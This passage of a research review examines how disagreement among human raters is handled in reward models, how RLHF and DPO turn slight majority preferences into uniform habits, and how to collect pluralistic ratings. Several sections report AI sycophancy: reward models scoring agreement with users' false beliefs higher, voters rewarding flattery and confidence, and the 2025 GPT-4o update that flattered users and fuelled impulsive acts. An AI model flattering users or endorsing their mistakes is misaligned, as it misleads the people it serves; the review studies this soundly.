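Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply was 356 words long and the other was 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in taste or ambiguous prompts rather than raters' mistakes.

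The researchers inferred the causes by reading the replies, without asking the raters, so they may have missed some disagreements caused by carelessness. The samples are small, and any of the larger percentages could be off by about ten points. The list of causes has no category for warmth, flattery or candour, so some splits over tone may be counted under other headings. A reply that opens with sympathy is also longer, for example, so a split over its tone may be counted as one over length. The figures on refusals bear more directly on character. In MultiPref, raters often split over how a model should refuse, even when both replies refused.

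Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models give split pairs a smaller score gap than pairs on which raters agree. In theory they should, at least if the developer trains on every label, and an evenly split pair should get a gap of zero. But in practice a reward model scores new replies by their resemblance to old ones, and it may have learned that longer replies usually win without learning that raters disagree about length.

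The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice or all the labels, and tested them on 500 new pairs. They measured how well a small gap between the two responses' rewards identified the pairs that strongly split raters, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on all the labels didn't help. Two larger public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

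Scores below 0.5 mean that the gaps were, if anything, slightly larger on split pairs, perhaps because people split strongly only when two replies differ in an obvious way, which also affects a reward model's scores. Still, a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly had a larger average gap on pairs where raters agreed on a winner (1.57 points) than on split pairs (1.22) or pairs that most raters called a tie (0.86). The ranges evidently overlapped too much for the gaps to sort individual pairs.

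AI models that judge replies have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one such judge named a winner for 74% of the pairs that split the raters and 73% of the pairs with an agreed winner. When raters had split between complying with a request and refusing it, the judge favoured the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would be settling how readily their own model refuses requests where people disagree.

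### Several acceptable replies

A rater who has to pick one of two replies may find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three AI replies to each prompt separately, as acceptable or not. The prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, and three people judged the replies to each of the 107 prompts in the final data. For 85 of these prompts (79%), more than one reply had majority support (at least two of the three people accepted it), so choosing a single winner would discard other replies that most raters accepted.

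The paper's introductory example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. A reward model trained to favour one answer would score the other lower, although each is right from a different point of view.

The 79% figure is weak evidence that these prompts have several valid answers for cultural reasons. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one reply with majority support. The figure is therefore mainly a result of people accepting most replies. Participants' written justifications are better evidence for the cultural explanation.

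Chua and colleagues also report that when they kept a single winner for each prompt, the reply in position A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14. When they counted every reply with majority support, the totals were 79, 80 and 73. With only three raters, many prompts must have had ties for first place, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could explain much of A's lead.

Widespread acceptance should partly reassure a developer. If most people would accept either a warm reply or a blunt one, those who preferred the losing reply aren't much worse off with the winner. But a forced choice can't distinguish this case from one where 38% of users find the winning reply intolerable. Training can also turn a small score gap into a consistent habit, and a manner people would accept once may annoy them in every reply.

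### The case for filtering out disagreement

Some developers deliberately remove conflicting labels, with good results. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reduced a collection of 40 million public comparisons to 26 million for training. Human annotators first checked a small part of the data. AI models then labelled more of it, using the human-checked examples as a guide. Finally, reward models trained on the checked data helped decide which of the remaining comparisons to keep.

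In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models "spurious correlations", such as a preference for a certain text format. They call the finding under-studied and give no figures for it. They also don't explain why it happens, but a plausible explanation is that the opposite preferences cancel out. Suppose half the raters prefer warm replies and half prefer blunt ones, while both halves slightly favour bullet points. Bullet points would then be the only reliable clue to which reply won, so the reward model would learn to reward them.

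The evidence that careful labelling helps is much stronger. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to an early version of the training set produced almost no improvement, while filtered data kept improving the results. In a separate test, the team compared three ways of having people check the data, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
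|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and the qualities to look for | 72.1 |
| Also detailed rules, a search engine and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The best final model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. The new model was also much less swayed by style. On test pairs where the worse reply was presented more attractively, it picked the better one 93.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the older model. If conflicting labels teach reward models to rely on formatting, preserving every disagreement could make a chatbot's manner worse for everyone.

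These gains may not have come from removing differences of taste. The team estimates that about three-quarters of the comparisons were objective, and most of the data concerned information-seeking or coding, where a rater can simply be wrong. In the data Zhang and colleagues examined, 14% to 24% of disagreements involved errors, which a developer has good reason to correct. The Skywork annotators also followed set criteria for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, and discarded pairs when they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may not fully capture minority preferences.

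Their early experiments also suggest an alternative, which is to write down what preference each pair is supposed to express. This let the team keep conflicting preferences apart and so avoid the spurious correlations. It also makes visible what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. For example, preferring a warm answer for a user who wants comfort doesn't conflict with preferring a blunt one for a user who wants a quick answer.

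### Whether the benchmarks could reveal a lost minority

Nearly all the tests in the seven benchmarks check whether a reward model scores a designated better reply above a worse one. Several use questions with verifiable answers, or pairs in which a small change has introduced a factual error, so there is no minority view for the reward model to lose. Liu and colleagues observe that the test pairs they reviewed showed a strong preference signal.

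One benchmark, PPE Preference, does use ordinary people's votes, about 16,000 of them from Chatbot Arena. The best Skywork model predicted 79.8% of these votes, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open models. This is the strongest evidence for filtering, because it suggests that much of what looked like noise or taste was predictable. The 79.8% is also well above the 66% at which Prolific's predictions levelled off, though the voters and conversations were different.

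Even this benchmark can't show what happened to a minority's preferences. In the opening example, a reward model that always favours warmth predicts 62% of votes, and no reward model that gives each reply a single score can do better. Its accuracy is the same whether the score gap is 0.49 or 5. A developer could delete every label from the people who prefer bluntness, train a reward model that strongly favours warmth, and see no change in benchmark accuracy.

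Among the benchmarks, the closest test of rater disagreement is a RewardBench v2 category for prompts with several equally correct answers. The best Skywork model scored 83.9 there, below at least two competitors that scored above 90. But a factual question with several correct answers is different from a disagreement between two groups of raters about what manners a model should have.

A benchmark could detect the loss by reporting accuracy separately for raters who usually side with the majority and those who usually don't. It could also test whether score gaps shrink on split pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did. The Skywork model they tested, an earlier one from the same team, scored 0.49, no better than guessing, even though it had been among the highest-scoring open models on the original RewardBench.

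## What training on human ratings does to a model's manner

In the example of the warm reply and the blunt one, the warm reply wins 62% of comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.49 points higher. A language model that matched its raters' choices would write the warm reply 62% of the time, but one trained to earn high scores will usually write it far more often.

### From a majority to a habit

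In theory, the best trade-off between a high score and the penalty for drifting from the original model gives each reply a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(r / b)

where r is the reply's score and b is the strength of the penalty. For two replies, this means that

new odds = original odds × e^(score gap / b)

If the model was equally likely to write either reply and b is 0.1, the odds in favour of the warm one become e^4.9, or about 134 to 1, so the model writes the warm reply 99.3% of the time.

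Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that DPO leads to the same result. They report that developers usually set b between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained model writes the warm reply if it was equally likely to write either reply before training.

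| Raters' choices that favour the warm reply | b = 1 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 54% | 54% | 83% | over 99.99% |
| 62% | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Small differences between groups of raters can therefore produce large differences between models. Suppose younger raters choose the warm reply 54% of the time and older raters choose it 46% of the time. With b at 0.1, a model trained on the younger group's choices writes the warm reply 83% of the time, and one trained on the older group's choices writes it 17% of the time.

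A nearly uniform manner isn't always a mistake. Slocum and colleagues point out that if raters disagree because of random errors, favouring the majority's choice removes the errors. Even when the disagreement is real, variety alone does little for the minority. If 62% of users always want warmth and 38% always want bluntness, a model that is warm in a random 62% of its replies gives users what they want 53% of the time, compared with 62% for a model that is always warm. To do better, the model would need information about the user.

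### What weakens or strengthens the effect

The formula describes the model that training would produce if it ran to completion. In practice, developers stop earlier, and the result also depends on the original model, the penalty and the range of replies.

With a gap of 0.49 and b at 0.1, a model that originally wrote the warm reply 1% of the time would end up writing it 57% of the time, while one that started at 0.1% would reach only 12%. With b at 1, the model that started at 1% would reach only 1.6%, so a strong penalty can preserve a habit that most raters dislike. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reports experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, in which this kind of lopsided starting point led training to discard minority preferences.

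*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, explains that with no penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring reply every time. The model approaches this strategy gradually. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when training only maximises the expected score, a slight early lead for one outcome keeps growing, even if the lead began by chance. How much variety remains therefore depends on when the developer stops training.

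Real models can produce a huge number of replies, and some blunt replies are much better than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that how often a trained model gives each kind of reply depends on the average of e^(r/b) among replies of that kind. When b is small, that average depends heavily on the best replies. Suppose warm replies all score 0.49 points above ordinary blunt ones, but one blunt reply in a hundred scores 2 points above the other blunt ones. With b at 1, the trained model is warm 61% of the time. With b at 0.1, it writes one of the exceptional blunt replies almost every time. Strong training, meaning a small b, therefore doesn't always exaggerate the majority's taste in manner, because an unusually good reply can score highest despite its tone.

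Some developers leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model to pick the best of several candidate replies. If each candidate is equally likely to be warm or blunt, and warmth raises the score and nothing else affects it, picking from seven candidates produces a warm reply 99.2% of the time. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, because the highest-scoring reply is chosen however small its lead.

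Slocum and colleagues propose a way to keep more variety. The usual penalty does two jobs at once, because it keeps the model close to the original and also keeps its replies varied. They split it into two parts with separate strengths, b for closeness and a for variety:

new probability ∝ original probability^(b/a) × e^(r/a)

When a is set to 1, two replies that were equally likely at first end up in the same proportions as the raters' choices. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the method gave more varied replies at a given level of quality than the usual remedy of adding randomness when the model picks each word. Quality still fell once the variety became large, possibly because matching the raters exactly also means reproducing their mistakes. The researchers therefore recommend a setting between the standard one and full proportionality.

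### Which traits win comparisons

To predict a trained model's manner, a developer needs to know which traits the winning replies tend to have. Findeis and colleagues built their toolkit, Feedback Forensics, to measure this. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of replies and decides which one shows a trait more, or that neither does. The toolkit then compares these decisions with people's choices, using a measure called strength:

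strength = κ × share of pairs to which the trait is relevant

The order of the replies is random, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. If a trait is relevant to every pair and has a strength of 0.17, the winning reply therefore has that trait 58.5% of the time.

The researchers applied this to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024. The table lists the five traits most associated with winning and the five most associated with losing.

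| Trait of the reply | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Confident replies tended to win and replies that admitted uncertainty tended to lose, which is worrying for a developer who wants a candid model. If confidence itself caused the wins associated with it, and mattered in every pair, the more confident reply would win 55% of the time. Training with b at 0.1 would raise that to 88%.

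These are only correlations. Longer replies tend to have more formatting and more examples, so people may have been choosing for just one of these qualities. Confident replies may also be correct more often. The low figures for refusals and avoidance are hard to compare with the rest, because a trait that is relevant to few pairs can't have a high strength even if people strongly dislike it. The results for tone also depend on Gemini's reading, and in the researchers' own test, described earlier, two people barely agreed on when confidence was relevant.

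Expert raters rewarded the same traits less strongly than non-experts did. In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs. The strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For formal language, it was 0.10 and 0.11 for experts, 0.12 and 0.13 for non-experts, and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules of thumb. Experts may also have given more weight to qualities the toolkit doesn't test. Either way, a developer who replaced human raters with this AI judge would probably get a more formal model.

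PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations focus on controversial and value-laden topics. As in Chatbot Arena, winning replies tended to be longer, more confident and more factually correct. Unlike in Chatbot Arena, they also tended to be more polite and less casual. People may want a more careful manner when discussing abortion than when asking for a recipe, or PRISM's participants may have different tastes from Chatbot Arena's visitors. Both the topics and the people differ, so comparing the two datasets can't separate these explanations.

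Two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick differed greatly in manner. In April 2025, Meta released one version publicly, while an experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts that the experimental one had answered and compared the replies. The experimental version was more verbose (0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96), was more enthusiastic (0.95), engaged more actively with the user (0.95) and was less formal (−0.37). The figures give the strength of each difference; 0.97 means that the experimental version gave the longer reply in at least 97% of pairs.

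Chatbot Arena's voters had rewarded length and formatting most in 2024, so the result is what one would expect if Meta had trained the experimental version to win votes. But the comparison only measures the replies, so it can't show how Meta trained either version. Enthusiasm, one of the largest differences between the versions, wasn't among the five traits most associated with winning in the 2024 data.

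### The reward for flattery

Prolific measured how much voters rewarded sycophancy, using 49,383 votes from its June 2026 update. An AI model scored each conversation for sycophancy, length and substance (how far the chatbot achieved what the user wanted). Prolific then calculated how much a higher score on each measure improved a model's odds of winning, both across all votes and after allowing for each model's overall strength. The percentages in brackets show how often a reply would win if it scored one standard deviation higher than its rival and the two were otherwise evenly matched.

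| Quality | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, allowing for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 (60%) | 1.28 (56%) |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 (57%) | 1.12 (53%) |
| Verbosity | 0.94 (48%) | 0.96 (49%) |

People rewarded substance more than flattery. In Prolific's count, the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering about 2.5 times as often as a less effective answer won with the help of length or flattery. Still, even a small reward for flattery can matter after training. With b at 0.1, the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal replies appears 76% of the time if the odds ratio is 1.12, and 95% of the time if it is the pooled figure of 1.33.

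It is uncertain whether 1.33 or 1.12 better predicts what a reward model learns. A reward model isn't told which model wrote a reply, so pooled votes could teach it the larger reward for sycophancy. But it is trained on the text of the replies, so it could learn to reward whatever else makes the stronger models' answers better. Prolific attributes most of the gap between the two figures to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation looks backwards, because if weak models flattered more, flattery would be associated with losing and the pooled figure would be too low. The drop from 1.33 to 1.12 suggests instead that the more successful models had higher sycophancy scores, although Prolific reports that models that rely on flattery rank near the bottom.

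The scores also come from an AI judge, and Rehani and colleagues found that AI models treat enthusiasm as a much stronger sign of sycophancy than people do. Some of the measured reward for flattery could therefore be a reward for enthusiasm. Prolific's result on hedging is similar to Chatbot Arena's, since replies whose confidence better matched the evidence were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91).

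### Why the two sources differ on length

Findeis and colleagues found that longer replies tended to win, while Prolific found that longer replies lost slightly more often than they won. Both results could be right, because the replies and conversations were different.

In the 2024 data, longer replies also tended to have more structured formatting, and the winners had more examples, so length may have been a sign of a more complete answer. In Prolific's data, verbosity had almost no correlation with substance (−0.02), so a longer reply was no more likely to achieve what the user wanted. Newer models may all write enough to cover the question, in which case extra words only add reading time. Prolific's participants complained of "walls of text", but also praised models for being thorough.

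Prolific's participants also had a conversation of several turns with both models before voting, so long answers had more time to become tiresome. Differences between the voters probably explain less. Chatbot Arena's visitors chose to be there, whereas Prolific recruited from the general public, but the raters in MultiPref favoured length even more strongly than Chatbot Arena's visitors. Developers should therefore be careful about training on old comparisons, which may reward a length that people no longer want.

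### From flattery to false agreement

A preference for flattery is more serious when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's false belief. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores.

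Replies that agreed with the user scored higher than replies that corrected the user on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, adding more candidates made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user on these prompts and less likely to on the rest. The same training can therefore make a model more sycophantic about some questions and more honest about others. Although the scores favoured correction on most prompts, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the full set than the version it started from.

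These results show that a reward model's average scores can predict which way a model's manner will shift. They can't measure how often training makes models agree with real users, because the researchers wrote the mistakes into the prompts and told the model to produce equal numbers of agreeing and correcting replies.

Raters might favour replies that agree with a user's mistake because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is stronger when people rate replies to their own messages, since the person who holds the false belief is then rating the reply. Independent raters would often recognise the mistake. The researchers haven't tested this, but it is relevant to any developer who trains on user feedback.

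They also propose a correction, which subtracts just enough from the score of each agreeing reply to keep agreement with false beliefs at its original level. If agreement added 0.49 points to every reply, the correction would be 0.49. The rest of the reward stays the same, so the model can still learn to be warm. The correction relies on a detector to tell agreement from neutrality, which is difficult, especially when a user only hints at a belief. A model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

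### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues also trained seven open models on the ratings from their survey and looked at how the models' replies changed. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all were versions without the usual safety filtering. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then scored each reply for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether it was emotionally aware.

The first of four experiments used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Each reply counted as either aware or not, so this is about five more aware replies per hundred. Models trained on White raters' data scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters' data. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models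 trained on men's.

The results for emotional awareness seem odd at first, because Black raters and conservatives were more likely in the survey to call a reply emotionally aware. One possible explanation is that they called some replies aware that GPT-4o mini would not. Training on their ratings would then teach a model to write more of those replies, and GPT-4o mini would give that model lower scores. Another is that when a group calls most replies aware, its ratings give DPO fewer clear contrasts to learn from.

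The ranking of the models therefore depends on the judge. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini against two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't show whether its judgments of emotion are closer to those of White liberals or Black conservatives. If Black raters had scored the trained models, the model trained on their ratings might have ranked higher. The experiment is good evidence that the source of the ratings changes a model's replies, but only weak evidence that one group's ratings make a model more emotionally aware.

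### Scales and disagreement

The second experiment compared rating scales. Training on the original five-point toxicity ratings cut the models' toxicity by 0.242. The reduction was 0.225 when the researchers merged the ratings into three levels and 0.198 when they merged them into two, agree or disagree. They conclude that the five-point scale was 22% more effective than the two-point one.

The raters used only the five-point scale, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered a simpler question. The two-point version also dropped every neutral rating, which left less data. Merging "disagree" with "strongly disagree" removes some comparisons too, because DPO needs one reply to rank above another. Still, the result gives developers a reason to hesitate before discarding information about how strongly raters feel.

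In the third experiment, which is the most relevant to pooling, the researchers compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters, again using toxicity ratings. The last column is estimated from the survey's totals of 5,475 ratings for 1,761 replies, with some disagreement on about 85% of them.

| Method | Change in toxicity | Labels left for training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
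| Average the ratings for each reply | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 | about 260 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating was 53% more effective than majority voting, and conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their result for averaging weakens that conclusion. Averaging hides disagreement, because a reply that three people rated 3 gets the same label as one that they rated 1, 3 and 5. Yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating, and they found no clear difference between the two.

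Differences in the amount of data explain part of the pattern. Keeping only unanimous replies left about 5% as many labels as keeping every rating, so that method's poor result is weak evidence on whether agreement makes for better labels. Using one rater's rating discarded about two-thirds of the data. A fairer test would give every method the same number of labels.

Averaging beat majority voting even though both left one label per reply, so data volume can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that three people choosing among five options often give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. A majority vote is then no better than one rater's answer, which fits the similar results for majority voting and using a single rater. Averaging uses all three answers and cancels out some of their random errors.

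The experiment therefore supports using all the ratings, but it doesn't show that preserving disagreement helps the minority. Training on every rating still produces a single model with one manner for everyone. The experiment also measured success by lower toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o mini, and didn't test whether people with unusual views were happier with the replies.

### DPO against GRPO

The fourth experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO cut toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO cut toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029.

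This doesn't establish that DPO is generally better for shaping character. DPO learns from replies that participants rated. GRPO has to score replies that they never saw, so its success depends on how well the ratings carry over to new text. Different settings might also have narrowed the gap.

Training a model on one trait with DPO can also change another. Training against toxicity alone cut toxicity by 0.243 and raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness did (0.083). Training for emotional awareness alone cut toxicity by roughly 0.15. Either the two qualities go together in the models' replies or GPT-4o mini doesn't reliably distinguish them, a problem some human raters also have. A developer who trains for one trait should check the others too.

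### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user ratings changing a model's character is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

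OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift.

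A small change in the weight of each signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering reply 0.5 points above the honest one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.14 points. With b at 0.1 and a model that was equally likely to give either reply before training, the trained model flatters 20% of the time. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply leads by 0.10 points and the model flatters 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

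ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own messages, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. The case is consistent with their conjecture but does not prove it, because several things changed at once and OpenAI published no experiment that separates them. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before the release, a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The warning signs came from expert testers who disagreed with the majority. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to go ahead because of the positive signals from users.

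Approval in a short trial is also a poor guide to whether people will want the same manner every day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy and promised to consider blocking releases over personality problems, even when user trials look good. Under that policy, OpenAI could have blocked the April update because a few expert testers had doubts about it.

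## Collecting ratings that keep disagreement visible

The expert testers who doubted the April update could explain what bothered them, but a thumbs-up records only that one user liked one reply. To model disagreement, a developer needs several comparisons from each rater, several raters for each prompt, replies that differ in the relevant trait, and some record of raters' reasons.

### Several comparisons from each rater

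Consider again the population in which 60% of raters choose the warm reply with probability 0.9 and 40% choose it with probability 0.2. Single comparisons can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone chooses the warm reply 62% of the time. If each rater makes two such comparisons, the chance that both choices are warm is

0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.502

If all raters were alike, it would be only 0.62² = 0.384. The table adds a third population, in which 24% of raters always want warmth and the other 76% have no preference and pick at random.

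| Population | One comparison: warm | Two comparisons: both warm | One of each | Both blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses warmth 62% of the time | 62% | 38.4% | 47.1% | 14.4% |
| 60% choose it 90% of the time, 40% choose it 20% of the time | 62% | 50.2% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| 24% always choose it, 76% pick at random | 62% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 19.0% |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from noise, however many a developer collects. A developer can separate the two by collecting repeated labels from the same rater. The lasting part is the rate at which two raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with themselves. In the 60/40 population, these rates are 47.1% and 23.6%, so half of the disagreement between raters is lasting.

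Repeated choices can't identify the indifferent raters in the third population, because people with weak preferences would also switch often. A "no preference" button would reveal which raters are indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs both repeated choices and "no preference" responses to separate taste, noise and indifference, but could collect the repeated choices on a small subset of comparisons. They also caution that lasting disagreement isn't always meaningful, because a rater who misreads the question the same way every time would produce it too.

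Measuring how strongly raters feel takes more repeats. In the earlier example where reply A wins 51.8% of comparisons, the average score gap favours reply B by 0.52. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, give a way to estimate that gap. If a rater picks A in W out of d comparisons of the same pair, the estimate is

gap = H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0

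The developer then averages over raters. In the example, even with unlimited raters, the average favours A when each rater makes fewer than six comparisons. With six, it favours B by only 0.004, and with ten, by 0.09. Gölz and colleagues had already shown that one comparison per person can be too few to rank replies by average utility, even with unlimited people. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeated comparisons each rater must make grows only slowly as the difference in average utility shrinks.

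Their proof assumes that each repeat is an independent choice, but a real rater would remember the first answer. Users also rarely supply that much data. Chatbot Arena's 240,000 votes up to January 2024 came from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. A more practical approach is to show each rater many different prompts, each with a pair of replies that differ in the same way, such as one warm and one blunt. This works only if a rater's preference for warmth carries over from one prompt to the next, and someone might want sympathy about a lost job but not about a tax form.

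### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), discussed earlier, keeps a record of each rater. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and surveyed them about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two related to their values and two on something controversial.

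Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that earlier numbers wouldn't influence later ones. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. A slider records how strongly people feel, and this information helped training in the experiment by Ali and colleagues.

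Every rating carries an ID that links it to the rater's other ratings and survey answers. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same replies. Kirk and colleagues found that even when people happened to ask the same question, their preferences still differed. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

They also calculated that even the most popular model among Americans would win only 45% of the time against three others chosen at random, and concluded that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That is plausible, but the 45% figure is weak evidence for it, because a person who picked another model may have liked the popular one almost as much.

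### Several raters for each prompt

To find out which replies divide people, a developer needs several people to judge each reply. Three to five raters is usual, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), but that is often too few. If a pair of replies splits the population evenly, three raters will all choose the same reply 25% of the time, making the pair look uncontroversial. This happens 6% of the time with five raters and 0.2% with ten.

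Even ten raters give only a rough estimate of the share who prefer each reply. If raters overall are evenly split on a pair, there is an 11% chance that at least eight of the ten will favour the same reply.

### Candidates that differ

Raters can't express a taste if none of the candidate replies match it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of how voting theory applies to AI training, uses the term "ballot design" for the choice of candidates, the format and the instructions.

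Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether ordinary candidate replies differ enough. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four replies. Three came from a hand-picked set, with two expressing opposing values and one balancing them, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

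Most of the sets varied along one of two dimensions from international research on values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. The countries resembled one another on both dimensions, but people within each country varied widely.

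The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

The 41% probably understates how many people the models suit. The main analysis excluded every choice of the ordinary Llama reply, because including them would have skewed the options towards the values that models favour. Americans chose that reply 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% by chance. With these choices excluded, a typical American's score on each dimension is based on only about three choices. People with identical tastes could get quite different scores from so few, whereas each model's score averages over all the relevant prompts.

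The evidence that ordinary candidate replies are too similar is stronger. When models wrote four replies independently, the set included at least one traditional reply 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented reply 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues had a model write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

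To see how this affects training, the researchers paired prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate replies. GPT-4o picked the reply in each set that best expressed a chosen value. They then used four methods to steer models towards that value, and GPT-4o judged how often the steered model expressed it more than the original did. The table shows the results of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards traditional values, where 50% means no change.

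| Method | Independent replies from one model | PRISM's replies from 21 models | Deliberately varied replies from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding chosen replies to the prompt as examples | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Training on the chosen replies | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| The same, then DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| The same as the second row, then GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% |

The methods fail when the candidate replies express the same values, because the choice of a winner is then close to arbitrary. Using 21 models barely helps, since they tend to respond in similar ways. Deliberately varied replies gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases, across four values, four methods and two models. Training on ordinary candidates did have some effect in a few cases. For self-expression, DPO reached 68% with independent replies from one model, compared with 96% with varied ones.

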